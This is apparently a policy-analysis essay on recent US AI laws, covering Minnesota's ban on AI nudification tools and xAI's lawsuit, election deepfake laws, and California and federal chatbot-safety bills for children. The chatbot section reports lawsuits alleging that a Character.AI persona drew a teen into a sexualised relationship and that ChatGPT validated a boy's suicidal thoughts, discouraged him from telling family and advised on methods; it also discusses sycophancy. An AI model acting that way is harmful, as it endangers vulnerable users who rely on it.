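| A studio makes a nude scene for an actor who prefers not to undress on set | Yes, because art is not exempt |
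| A clinic shows a patient how her chest might look after surgery | Yes, because medicine is not exempt |
| A newspaper makes an example for a story about fakes | Yes, because news is not exempt |
| An artist paints the same nude by hand in a photo editor | No, because that takes skill |

A newspaper that only printed someone else's fake would not break this law, because it regulates the tool, not publication. The student would not break it either. The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 5114* (2026), a separate bill introduced in May, would make it a crime to nudify another person's image.

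Minnesota's ban takes its definition of "intimate part" from an older criminal statute, and that definition includes the inner thigh, as the law professor Jeff Kosseff pointed out in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The state accepts that the ban therefore covers swimwear. It argues that a competitive swimmer chooses to appear in a Speedo, but someone whose fully clothed photo is altered to show them in one does not. The broad definition lets the law cover much of what Grok did, and is one of xAI's main complaints.

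### Why courts are strict about content

American courts are stricter with laws that restrict speech based on what it says. If a city bans all loudspeakers after 10 p.m., courts apply intermediate scrutiny because the ban covers every message equally. The ban must serve a substantial public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. If the city banned only loudspeaker attacks on the mayor, courts would apply strict scrutiny and ask whether any less restrictive rule would work as well. Courts are stricter in the second case because officials who can choose which messages to forbid may choose the ones that embarrass them.

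Whether a picture violates a ban on fake nudes usually depends on what the picture shows. That is enough to raise the question of whether strict scrutiny applies, even though the ban is not meant to silence opinions. The First Amendment does not protect a few categories of speech, including obscenity and sexual images of real children, and the Supreme Court has been very reluctant to add new ones.

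In 2020 Minnesota's highest court applied strict scrutiny to an earlier state law that made it a crime to share private sexual images without consent, and upheld the law because of its limits. The technology writer Mike Masnick lists the court's reasons in an article attacking the new ban, *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (Masnick, 2026). The new ban differs from the earlier law on nearly all of them.

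| | Older law on sharing images | HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Sexual images that the person could reasonably expect to stay private | Realistic images of an intimate part that the original did not show |
| State of mind | The defendant shared the image intentionally | None required |
| Consent | Only images shared without it | Makes no difference |
| Exemptions | Seven, including medicine, research, commercial images and matters of public interest | One, for tools that need skill |

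The comparison is somewhat unfair to HF 1606, which carries only civil penalties, while the older law could send a person to prison. But the bill's drafters already had a state law that had passed the strictest constitutional test, and a court opinion explaining why. They kept neither that law's consent limit nor its exemptions. Congress likewise could have used copyright law's safeguards as a model for the Take It Down Act, but left them out.

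### xAI's case and the state's reply

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It concedes that Minnesota probably has a compelling interest in stopping people from making and spreading nudes of others without consent. Its claim is overbreadth, the doctrine that lets a court strike down a whole law if too many of the things it forbids are protected speech, compared with those it may properly forbid.

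xAI's complaint included mock pictures of President Trump and Musk in scant clothing to show what Minnesota might now treat as nudification. MPR News' *Elon Musk's company sues Minnesota over new law to bar manipulated images* (2026) also quotes xAI's warning that "restored or animated family photographs" would suffer because the company would have to limit its service in the state. The law has no safe harbour for a company that tries hard to prevent misuse. TechSpot reported xAI's calculation that, at the maximum penalty of $500,000 per use, 100,000 images could cost a company $50 billion.

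The attorney general's office made four main arguments in reply:

- Grok's image generator is a tool. Regulating what a tool can do is regulating conduct, so xAI has no speech of its own at stake and intermediate scrutiny applies.
- People can still create the same pictures in other ways. An adult who wants a nude photo of herself can take one, and a satirist can use Photoshop.
- The law exempts parody, since it covers only images that a reasonable person would take for the real body.
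- Other laws act too late. Someone has to find the picture and then identify who made it, and more than half of victims don't know who did.

The state's arguments on parody are hard to reconcile. Its lawyers wrote that a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman is acceptable if it is made without an automatic tool, which suggests that the AI version is not. They then wrote that the law fully exempts satire. A realistic picture can be an obvious joke even if viewers would take the chest for the politician's own.

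The argument about consent is also weak, because the actor in the table above wants a simulated picture so that nobody has to photograph her naked. The exemption for skill may work less well over time, since photo editors increasingly have AI features that do the work for the user.

The argument about timing is stronger. xAI said in its complaint that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Laws against making and sharing such images already existed and had not stopped this. The state compared relying on those laws to putting out buckets instead of fixing the leak. xAI also gave no figures for how many lawful pictures the ban would prevent, though recent Supreme Court case law requires a company challenging a whole law to show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional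 ones.

Kosseff thinks xAI has strong arguments, chiefly because liability doesn't depend on consent or on the company's state of mind. He also doubts that courts will soon settle whose rights count when someone uses an AI tool: the company's, the user's or the viewer's. Masnick, who has no sympathy for Musk or for nudifying apps, thinks the law is clearly unconstitutional. He notes that sexual images of children were already illegal and that nothing in HF 1606 is limited to minors, although its defenders often describe it as a child protection law.

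### Three refusals and a pause

The courts have not yet ruled on any of these arguments. xAI first asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts only until a judge can hold a proper hearing. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. In his two-page *Order* (Frank, 2026), he wrote that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested the harm was not immediate.

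xAI then sought a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends a law while a challenge to it is decided. Frank refused that on 4 September for much the same reason. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a tracker of lawsuits over state AI laws. He did give weight to the size of the vote. In a passage that the attorney general's office quoted in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), he noted that the state had enacted the law "democratically and nearly unanimously" and found that the public interest tipped steeply its way. Within days he also refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, as Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, reported.

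On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, paused the state's AI nudification ban while xAI appeals, which Frank had refused to do. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

Courts usually consider a challenger's chance of winning before they suspend a law, so the order is a modest sign that the judges took xAI's case seriously, though they may simply have disagreed with Frank about delay. The order's scope is also uncertain. News reports, such as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), described the whole law as on hold, but xAI had asked the trial court only to stop the state from enforcing it against xAI.

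The law had already had an effect before Frank's September ruling. xAI, which had promised in January to follow local law, had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and added controls based on location. It also reported moderating over 10% more image-editing prompts from the state, according to Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*. Nobody has published how many of the extra blocked prompts were harmless, the figure that would best test the claim that the law is overbroad.

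### Six answers for HF 1606

| Question | Answer | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Services that let users create realistic images of intimate parts a photo did not show | Covers much of what Grok did, but also consensual and harmless pictures |
| Trigger | Each access, download or use | Clear, but a company can be liable without knowing and despite real efforts |
| Duty | Do not allow nudifying, do it for users or advertise it | Simple, though no filter catches everything |
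| Exceptions | Tools that need the user's own skill | Poor, with nothing for consent, art, medicine or news |
| Enforcement | Penalties of up to $500,000 per use, and suits by the person shown for up to triple damages | Strong against a large company, probably weak against an anonymous site abroad |
| Correction | No scheduled review or sunset clause | Poor, though legislators can act fast when they see a fault |

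Legislators did correct one part of the law within weeks. It sends the money from penalties to groups that help victims of crime, and another act had changed those grant provisions by 21 May, according to *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026). But nobody with a vote was pressing legislators to narrow the ban.

Lawmakers had better options. In 2025 Texas made the owners of websites and apps liable for a nudified image if they knew the person shown had not consented, or if they failed to remove it promptly when told. That protects consensual images and companies acting in good faith, but it also rewards owners who avoid finding out. A middle course would exempt images made with consent and punish companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop nonconsensual ones.

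### Election deepfakes

In California, a court did reach the merits. In late July 2024, a video that looked like a Kamala Harris presidential campaign advertisement spread on X. It used a clone of her voice to mock her qualifications. Christopher Kohls, who made the video, had labelled it a parody, but Musk shared it without the label. Governor Gavin Newsom replied that such a video should be illegal and that he would soon sign a bill to make it so.

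On 17 September Newsom signed two relevant laws. One banned people from knowingly spreading materially deceptive election content, with malice, in the months around an election. The other made large platforms remove or label such content. He signed them less than eight weeks after the video but seven months after legislators introduced them in February. The video may have made him keener to sign, but the bills were not written in response to it.

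Kohls sued, and on 2 October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law in *Kohls v. Bonta*, calling the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". It allowed satire only with a label at least as large as the biggest text on screen, and on Kohls's video that label would have filled the screen. In August 2025 Mendez struck down both laws. The ban on spreading deceptive content failed strict scrutiny under the First Amendment because the state could have used narrower tools, such as defamation suits and public rebuttal. The duty on platforms conflicted with section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

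Both faults were easy to spot. Section 230 was 28 years old when Newsom signed, and courts have long given political speech and parody their strongest protection. California's lawmakers may have thought AI different enough to justify a new approach, but that would not explain the labeling rule. It had an ordinary drafting fault that a test on one short video would have exposed.

Minnesota's election law, enacted in May 2023, makes it a crime to spread a deepfake within 90 days before an election without the consent of the person shown. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the text, which applies to anyone who knows or reasonably should know that the item is fake and who intends to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls also challenged this law, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative.

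The Eighth Circuit refused to suspend Minnesota's political deepfake ban in February 2026. Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed before asking for the suspension, which undercut any claim of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The trial judge had decided that Kohls could not sue because the law did not cover his labelled parodies. X has brought its own suit against the law, which has survived so far.

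Minnesota's election deepfake law is still in force because its first challengers sued too late or lacked standing, and no court has found it constitutional. Its limits on consent and intent would help its defense, but it restricts political speech, and California's loss suggests such restrictions are very hard to defend. In July 2026, Kosseff thought Minnesota probably had a stronger case for its ban on nudifying tools than California had for its election law, because intimate images are easier to regulate than speech about candidates.

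| Law | Subject | Position in court |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's older law on sharing images | Sexual images | Upheld under strict scrutiny, 2020 |
| California's ban on deceptive election content | Political speech | Struck down under the First Amendment, 2025 |
| California's duty on platforms | Political speech | Struck down under section 230, 2025 |
| Minnesota's election law | Political speech | In force, merits undecided |
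| HF 1606 | Sexual images | On hold, merits undecided |

Of the three laws that courts have fully judged, the one on sexual images survived and the two on political speech did not, which fits the opposition view. The two undecided laws so far do not fit it. Five laws are too few for a firm conclusion, and they differ in more than subject. The older Minnesota law also had the most careful limits, and if HF 1606 is struck down, the most likely reason is that it lacks them.

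That would only partly support the haste view, because legislators had the 2020 opinion and ten busy weeks were enough time to read it. A better explanation may be that nobody in the legislature had a strong reason to argue for the exceptions. When xAI sued, Attorney General Keith Ellison wrote that there were worthy debates to have about AI and that "this is not one of them". A legislator who wanted an exemption for consensual pictures would have expected a similar reply. xAI had a strong reason to argue, but it did so in court after the law had passed.

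### The narrower bill that stalled

The DEFIANCE Act is more like the Minnesota law that survived, because it has limits based on both consent and state of mind. A couple who consensually make pictures of each other would not be liable under it. These limits would probably make it easier to defend in court than HF 1606, though it would still face questions about parody and public figures.

It is also less useful to victims who can't identify the person who made the pictures. HF 1606 avoids that problem by putting the duty on the tool's owner, whom a victim can usually name. The state could point to a company that changed its product within weeks of the law taking effect. A right to sue works slowly, and only for people who can afford a lawyer or find one willing to wait for payment.

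Both bills addressed harms to sympathetic victims and had almost no open opponents. Minnesota's legislature passed the broader one in ten weeks, and that law is now on hold. The House had not yet voted on the narrower one as of mid-November 2026.

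## Chatbots and children: when alarm does and does not produce a law

A chatbot that harms one child may help another with homework, whereas fake nude pictures have almost no defenders. Public alarm about chatbots and children has been high since late 2024. Since then, California has enacted two laws, its governor has vetoed a third bill, and Congress has enacted nothing. Comparing these outcomes helps test whether alarm decides the wording of laws, as the haste view expects.

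### Two deaths and a hearing

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets users talk with invented characters. Her suit alleges that one of these characters drew him into a sexualised relationship that contributed to his death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and advised him on methods. Legislators began citing the cases before any court had decided whether either family's account was true.

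In September 2025, parents of both boys testified to the Senate subcommittee on crime, chaired by Josh Hawley. The Federal Trade Commission and Congress were also investigating companies' chatbot policies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

Character.AI sells companionship, whereas most people use ChatGPT for information and practical tasks. A law that covered only apps marketed as companions would therefore miss ChatGPT, the product in the Raine case. Extending it to every chatbot capable of friendly conversation would also bring in tutors and translation tools.

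### SB 243 became weaker as alarm grew

Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator from San Diego, introduced SB 243 in early 2025, a few months after Garcia sued. She joined him at a press conference and testified for the bill at several hearings, according to his office.

News of the Raine suit broke on 26 August 2025, while the bill was awaiting its final votes. If alarm decided the wording, the bill should then have become stricter. Instead, legislators weakened it nine days later. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an analysis for members, lists the main changes:

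- A chatbot has to identify itself as artificial only if users might otherwise mistake it for a human.
- Companies have to send reminders every three hours only to users they know to be minors.
- Companies report on their own compliance instead of paying for outside audits.
- The bill exempts smart speakers and some video game characters.

The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support and called the result "little more than value signaling". Trade groups led by TechNet, which represents technology companies, still opposed the bill. They asked whether a chatbot that ran mock job interviews would be meeting a user's "social needs", and warned that a company might face a lawsuit over a glitch that delayed one reminder.

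The Assembly passed the amended bill 59 to 1, with 20 members not voting, and the Senate passed it 33 to 3, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). The Senate had passed an earlier version 28 to 5. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October, seven weeks after the news of the Raine suit and nearly a year after Garcia sued.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to AI systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It creates these duties and rights:

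1. Disclosure: if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human, its operator must clearly say that it is not.
2. Self-harm protocol: an operator may not run a companion chatbot without a published protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service.
3. Protection of minors: if an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.
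4. Private suits: anyone injured by a violation may sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

Garcia said after the signing that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to speak to a child about suicide. The law requires less than that, because it calls for a protocol but sets no standard for how well the protocol must work. The rule on sexual content applies to images and direct statements, so it may not cover sexual role-play in text, the kind of conversation her suit describes.

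Still, SB 243 would probably have changed something in both cases. Its self-harm protocol covers users of any age, so it doesn't depend on the company knowing a user is a child. But in a months-long conversation, a crisis-line referral may be one message among thousands.

### Why Newsom vetoed the stricter bill

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 within hours of signing SB 243. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the Assembly, wrote the vetoed bill, and Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, sponsored it. It would have banned companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of behaviours such as encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, having sexual conversations, and offering therapy without a professional's supervision. Another was excessive sycophancy, meaning that the chatbot puts validating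 the child's beliefs above factual accuracy or the child's safety.

The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) sets out both sides' arguments. Opponents, led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued roughly that if a general chatbot gave ordinary weight-loss tips to a teenager with an undisclosed eating disorder, those tips might count as encouragement. The company could be liable even though it could not have known about the disorder. Its safest course, they argued, would therefore be to exclude everyone under 18.

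They also objected to the clause on accuracy. If a seven-year-old asks whether Santa Claus is real, or a child asks whether a sick parent will die, a bluntly factual answer would not be kind. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), critics also complained that companies and regulators would have to decide what is factual.

Newsom largely accepted the argument about exclusion. He wrote that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, and that teenagers needed to learn how to use AI safely. He promised to work on a new bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

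His objection to the design is fairly strong. A company can test how often a chatbot does something, but it can't show that the chatbot is incapable of doing it. The word "foreseeably" helps little, because everybody can foresee that a language model will sometimes go wrong. A duty to take reasonable steps to prevent the listed behaviours would have avoided the problem. Supporters replied that the harms came from companies' own design choices, such as simulating intimacy. If a company can't offer a chatbot that is safe for children, excluding them may be the right result.

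Common Sense Media, in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by technology companies. CCIA (2025) had asked for a veto in September, arguing that the bill's definitions were ambiguous and its knowledge standards unreasonable. But the governor's agreement with the lobbyists doesn't show whether they persuaded or pressured him. The bill's supporters had also already accepted Senate amendments that removed several provisions that drew opposition, and votes against the bill in the Assembly then fell from 12 to 8.

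Alarm over the same deaths helped SB 243 and AB 1064 reach the governor in the same season, but it can't explain why he signed one and vetoed the other.

### Adam's Law

SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. Twelve days later, a committee was considering a bill by the same author to strengthen it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026).

OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly proposed a ballot measure that would have let California's voters adopt chatbot rules directly. They paused it because other child safety groups criticised the plan and preferred the ordinary legislative process. Two bills in the legislature then built on its framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. One was Padilla's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine.

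LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) records that Padilla introduced the bill on 17 February and that the Senate passed it 39 to 0 on 19 May. Legislators amended it again on 17 and 28 August, and the Assembly passed it 64 to 4 on 31 August. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The new act is about 5,900 words long, according to GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 1119* (2026), which makes it several times as long as SB 243.

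Its duties are also much heavier. According to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, a company must assess risks before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and must provide default settings that only a parent can change. An operator must notify a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or if it knows the child has engaged in self-harm. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the law also limits how long minors can use chatbots, and that companies could be liable if they fail to act.

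Of all the provisions in these laws, the duty to notify parents most clearly reflects a particular case. The Raines allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from turning to his family, and the law would make a company contact the family itself. This is some evidence that alarm affects a law's wording. But the duty became law a year after the suit, following several rounds of amendment, so it is not an example of haste. It may also have a drawback that the Raine case did not raise, since a teenager who is afraid of his parents may stop confiding in the chatbot, or may be in more danger once the company has told them.

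The opposition view predicts resistance to any expensive duty to redesign a product. The California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups did oppose Adam's Law in June, but few legislators voted against it, which is hard for that view to explain. However, the industry had already won some of what it wanted. The bill contained no ban on minors, and in April a coalition of business groups praised its general approach and its reliance on an existing system for age checks (CalChamber, *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119*, 2026). OpenAI supported the final law. The largest developers can also pay for risk assessments more easily than small rivals can.

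### Other states, and who copied whom

Between the start of 2025 and June 2026, legislators in 49 states and the District of Columbia introduced 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and on AI in fields such as health care, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). More than half the states had enacted at least one AI law by then, though not necessarily on chatbots.

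The laws in New York, California and Washington State overlap a good deal. New York acted first, in 2025, with rules on disclosure and self-harm. Washington's HB 2225 requires disclosure and bans chatbots from producing sexually explicit or otherwise harmful content for minors. Its sponsor, Lisa Callan, said she would have preferred a national law, "but we can't wait".

Some of the borrowing is easy to trace. AB 1064 took its definition of a companion chatbot from New York, to make the rules more uniform. Adam's Law amends SB 243 and relies on another California statute for its age checks. In Congress, the SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, would require risk assessments, crisis protocols, notice to parents and annual independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*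 (2026). These requirements are close to those in Padilla's bill. Schiff, who represents California, may have borrowed them or reached the same ideas another way. Copying lets legislators act quickly, but it also carries over any faults in the original.

### How a company decides who is a child

Special rules for minors work only if the company can tell who is a minor. Suppose a 14-year-old opens a chatbot account and types a birth date that makes him 30. The laws and bills differ greatly in how they treat him.

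| Rule | Where it appears | What happens to the 14-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| No age test | New York's 2025 law | He gets the same protection as an adult, and nothing extra |
| The company must know that he is a minor | SB 243 | It treats him as an adult unless it learns otherwise, though the self-harm protocol still protects him |
| The company must reasonably determine that he is not a child | AB 1064, from 2027 (vetoed) | His typed date would probably not be enough |
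| The device passes on an age bracket | Adam's Law | The company learns that he is a child if a parent entered his true age on the phone, but not if he set it up himself with a false one |
| The company must verify ages | GUARD Act (pending in Congress) | He probably fails the check, but adults have to go through it too |

The Tech Oversight Project disliked the knowledge rule in SB 243 because it thought operators could easily ignore signs of a user's age. But the rule has the advantage of not requiring companies to collect any information about users. An age verification rule protects more children but may require adults to provide documents or face scans before they can use an ordinary tool.

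The device signal, which comes from the 2025 Digital Age Assurance Act, is a compromise. The person who sets up a phone or computer states the user's age, and the operating system gives apps only the user's age bracket. According to a June 2026 California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of Adam's Law let companies either check ages this way or apply most of the protections to all users. The second option would have given companies no reason to ignore a user's age but would have put adults under rules meant for children.

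### Congress had plenty of bills

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, the month after the hearing. Of these bills, it is probably the most direct response to the alarm. It would require age verification, restrict companion chatbots for minors and create criminal penalties for making sexually explicit chatbot content available to children. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, but the full Senate had not voted on it as of June.

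Other bills were narrower. The CHATBOT Act would require parental controls, and the Youth AI Privacy Act would stop companies from training AI models on minors' personal information. In March 2026 even the White House, which has generally opposed regulating AI, endorsed parental controls and protection against sexual and self-harm content.

The House put its chatbot rules into the much larger KIDS Act, which it passed on 29 June 2026 by 267 votes to 117. That was 69.5% of those voting, slightly above the two thirds required under suspension of the rules. By contrast, only two House members voted against the Take It Down Act.

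The package combines a dozen or more bills that members had worked on for years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the package would require safeguards for minors who use AI chatbots, block private messaging for children under 13 and make pornographic websites check visitors' ages. The KIDS Act would also ban chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed professionals, which addresses part of the concern about unsupervised therapy behind AB 1064.

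The House package took years to prepare, but not everyone had time to read the result. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, argued that lawmakers needed longer to study it. She said she had not understood what it contained until she did her own analysis, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). She opposed the package, but her complaint is credible because its sponsors published the last revision three days before the vote.

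### What the duty of care would change

The main dispute was about social media, not chatbots. The KIDS Act centres on a version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first introduced in the Senate in 2022. Their version contains a duty of care that would require platforms to use "reasonable care" to avoid harming minors, according to MediaPost's *Senate Panel Advances Kids Safety Bills* (2026). The House version has no such duty.

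| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| What a platform must do | Establish and enforce "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" | Use reasonable care to avoid harming minors |
| Harms it must address | Threats of physical violence, sexual exploitation and abuse, drugs, gambling and financial harm from deceptive practices | A longer list, which includes eating disorders, depression, anxiety and compulsive use |

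Suppose an app notices that a 15-year-old lingers on dieting videos and shows her hundreds more, and she develops an eating disorder. The House version's duty on policies would not cover this, because eating disorders are not on its list. Under the Senate version, a regulator could ask whether the company had taken reasonable care when it designed the feed. If a drug dealer contacted her through the app, both versions would apply.

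Supporters of the duty say that weaker rules leave harmful products as they are. Blackburn argued that without it, companies would keep "putting profit before the safety of our children". Some also think the House version is worse than no law. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, said it would shield companies facing lawsuits that accuse them of harming children. Cantwell made a similar argument, pointing to cases that social media companies had recently lost in New Mexico and California.

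Opponents rely mainly on the First Amendment. Dieting videos, sad songs and posts about depression are all lawful speech. A company with a duty to prevent eating disorders might hide everything about food and weight from teenagers, including advice from people who have recovered. The harms on the House list mostly involve crimes or fraud, so acting on them puts less lawful speech at risk. Companies also object that the duty of care is less tested than the "reasonable" standards they are used to working under, an industry source told Roll Call.

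Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who negotiated the House compromise, sought to resolve the dispute by letting states pass and enforce stronger laws, including laws with a duty of care. He called his text "a floor, not the ceiling". But parents in a state without a stronger law would have only the federal rules. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, preferred the House version to the Senate version but thought both had the same constitutional flaw.

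The argument about design is hard to answer, because a company can have a good written policy on drug dealers and still build a feed that keeps children scrolling all night. The free speech objection is strongest against the longer list of harms. A duty limited to design features such as autoplay and late-night notifications might address both concerns, although companies would still argue that choosing what to show people is speech.

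### Four years of attention without a law

KOSA has had ample attention and votes. The Senate passed a version by 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not take it up. The current Senate bill has 76 co-sponsors. Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) reported that the Senate Commerce Committee approved it unanimously on 5 August 2026. The four bills the committee advanced that day, including KOSA, covered addictive design and AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reported that several senators had called the House package "toothless" and that Blumenthal had declared it "dead in the Senate" a week before the House voted.

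Public attention did not fade the way Downs's cycle predicts, because new lawsuits kept the subject in the news. The Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by California and 28 other states that it had designed features to addict children. Those states had sued in 2023, without waiting for KOSA. Like the robocall cases, the settlement suggests that older law covered more of the conduct than the campaign for a new statute implied.

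Kingdon's account fits better once we consider the competing proposals. A policy window needs a ready proposal, and here each chamber had its own. Alarm put pressure on Congress to do something for children, but didn't help it choose between "reasonable policies" and a duty of care. The stalemate may also suit members of both chambers, since representatives can tell voters that they passed the KIDS Act and senators can point to KOSA, without either accepting the other's text. This is a guess about motives, but it would explain why Congress has produced so little law on a subject with broad support.

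Blackburn was working with the White House on a package that would join KOSA to age verification, a property right in a person's voice and likeness, and limits on some state AI laws. Each addition made agreement harder by bringing its own opponents. Bundling also tied the House's parental controls for chatbots to a fight over social media, so they could not become law until the two chambers settled that fight.

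The annual defence bill was the last bill of 2026 likely to carry online safety legislation. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that in November senators put a child protection measure by Hawley and Dick Durbin into an amendment to the defence bill. The measure would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly helped it happen. It contains neither KOSA's duty of care nor rules on chatbots. Neither KOSA nor any of the chatbot bills appeared to have become law by early December. The current Congress ends in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

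### The design questions, and the first evidence

| Question | California's SB 243 | Chatbot provisions of the KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Chatbots that can sustain a relationship. Broad enough to include general chatbots, but unclear at the edges | AI chatbots that minors use, as part of a wider package |
| Trigger | The self-harm protocol protects everyone. Duties to minors start when the operator knows a user's age, which is weak | The package relies on what a platform "knows", which has the same weakness |
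| Duty | Exact on reminders, vague on what the protocol must achieve | Includes parental controls, which help only if parents use them, and a clear ban on posing as a licensed professional |
| Exceptions | Customer service bots, smart speakers and limited game characters. Clear, though critics thought them too generous | A late revision dropped technical feasibility as a factor in platforms' general safety policies, which leaves companies less room |
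| Enforcement | Suits by injured people for at least $1,000 per violation, with no agency assigned to the job | Federal and state officials |
| Correction | Public annual reports, but no scheduled review | States may pass stricter rules |

SB 243 does moderately well, and its weaknesses on minors and audits come mostly from the amendments of 4 September. Legislators had little time to examine these amendments, which arrived a week before the final votes. But the changes moved the bill towards what companies wanted while news coverage was pushing the other way. We would expect this if bargaining decides the wording, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that legislators simply wrote down the public's fears.

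Nobody can yet say whether SB 243 has protected anyone. From July 2027, companies must send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. Companies must report how many times they referred users to crisis services, but not how many users they had, how many were minors or what happened to users after a referral. If referrals double, the cause could be greater distress, better detection or more users. The office could learn much more if companies also reported how often their systems missed a user who needed help, which an outside auditor might have checked.

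## Whether slower laws turn out better and fast ones get repaired

Most of the laws examined so far passed during or soon after a scandal. Testing whether slower lawmaking does better requires laws that no single shock set off. Two examples are Colorado's 2024 AI Act, on biased software in hiring, lending and similar decisions, and the European Union's AI Act, which covers AI across the whole economy. Legislators had to rewrite both before their main duties took effect.

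### A Colorado law that never applied

The Colorado bill came from a bipartisan group of about 30 state lawmakers organised by the Future of Privacy Forum, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*. Its main sponsor, Democratic state senator Robert Rodriguez, also drew on a Connecticut bill that later failed. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the text originated in model legislation written by a company that sells HR software.

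Despite that preparation, the bill moved quickly. Rodriguez introduced it on 10 April 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed it 37 days later, on 17 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The House amended the bill and passed it by 41 votes to 22 on 8 May, and the Senate accepted the changes the same day. Although no shock prompted the law, it went from introduction to signing much faster than Minnesota's ban on nudifying tools, which took 14 months.

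The Act required companies that make or use AI for important decisions to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment based on race, sex or another protected characteristic. A company could show reasonable care by following a list of steps, such as assessing each system's impact and checking it for bias every year. This was a sensible compromise between a general standard and a list of features.

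The Colorado Technology Association complained that the bill was "rushed", that the industry had had little chance to "pressure test" it, and that its definition of AI could describe all software. Scherer, from the other side, thought its enforcement weak and its exemption for small businesses far too broad. Polis had reservations but signed it, since its duties would not start until February 2026 and he thought that left ample time for improvements.

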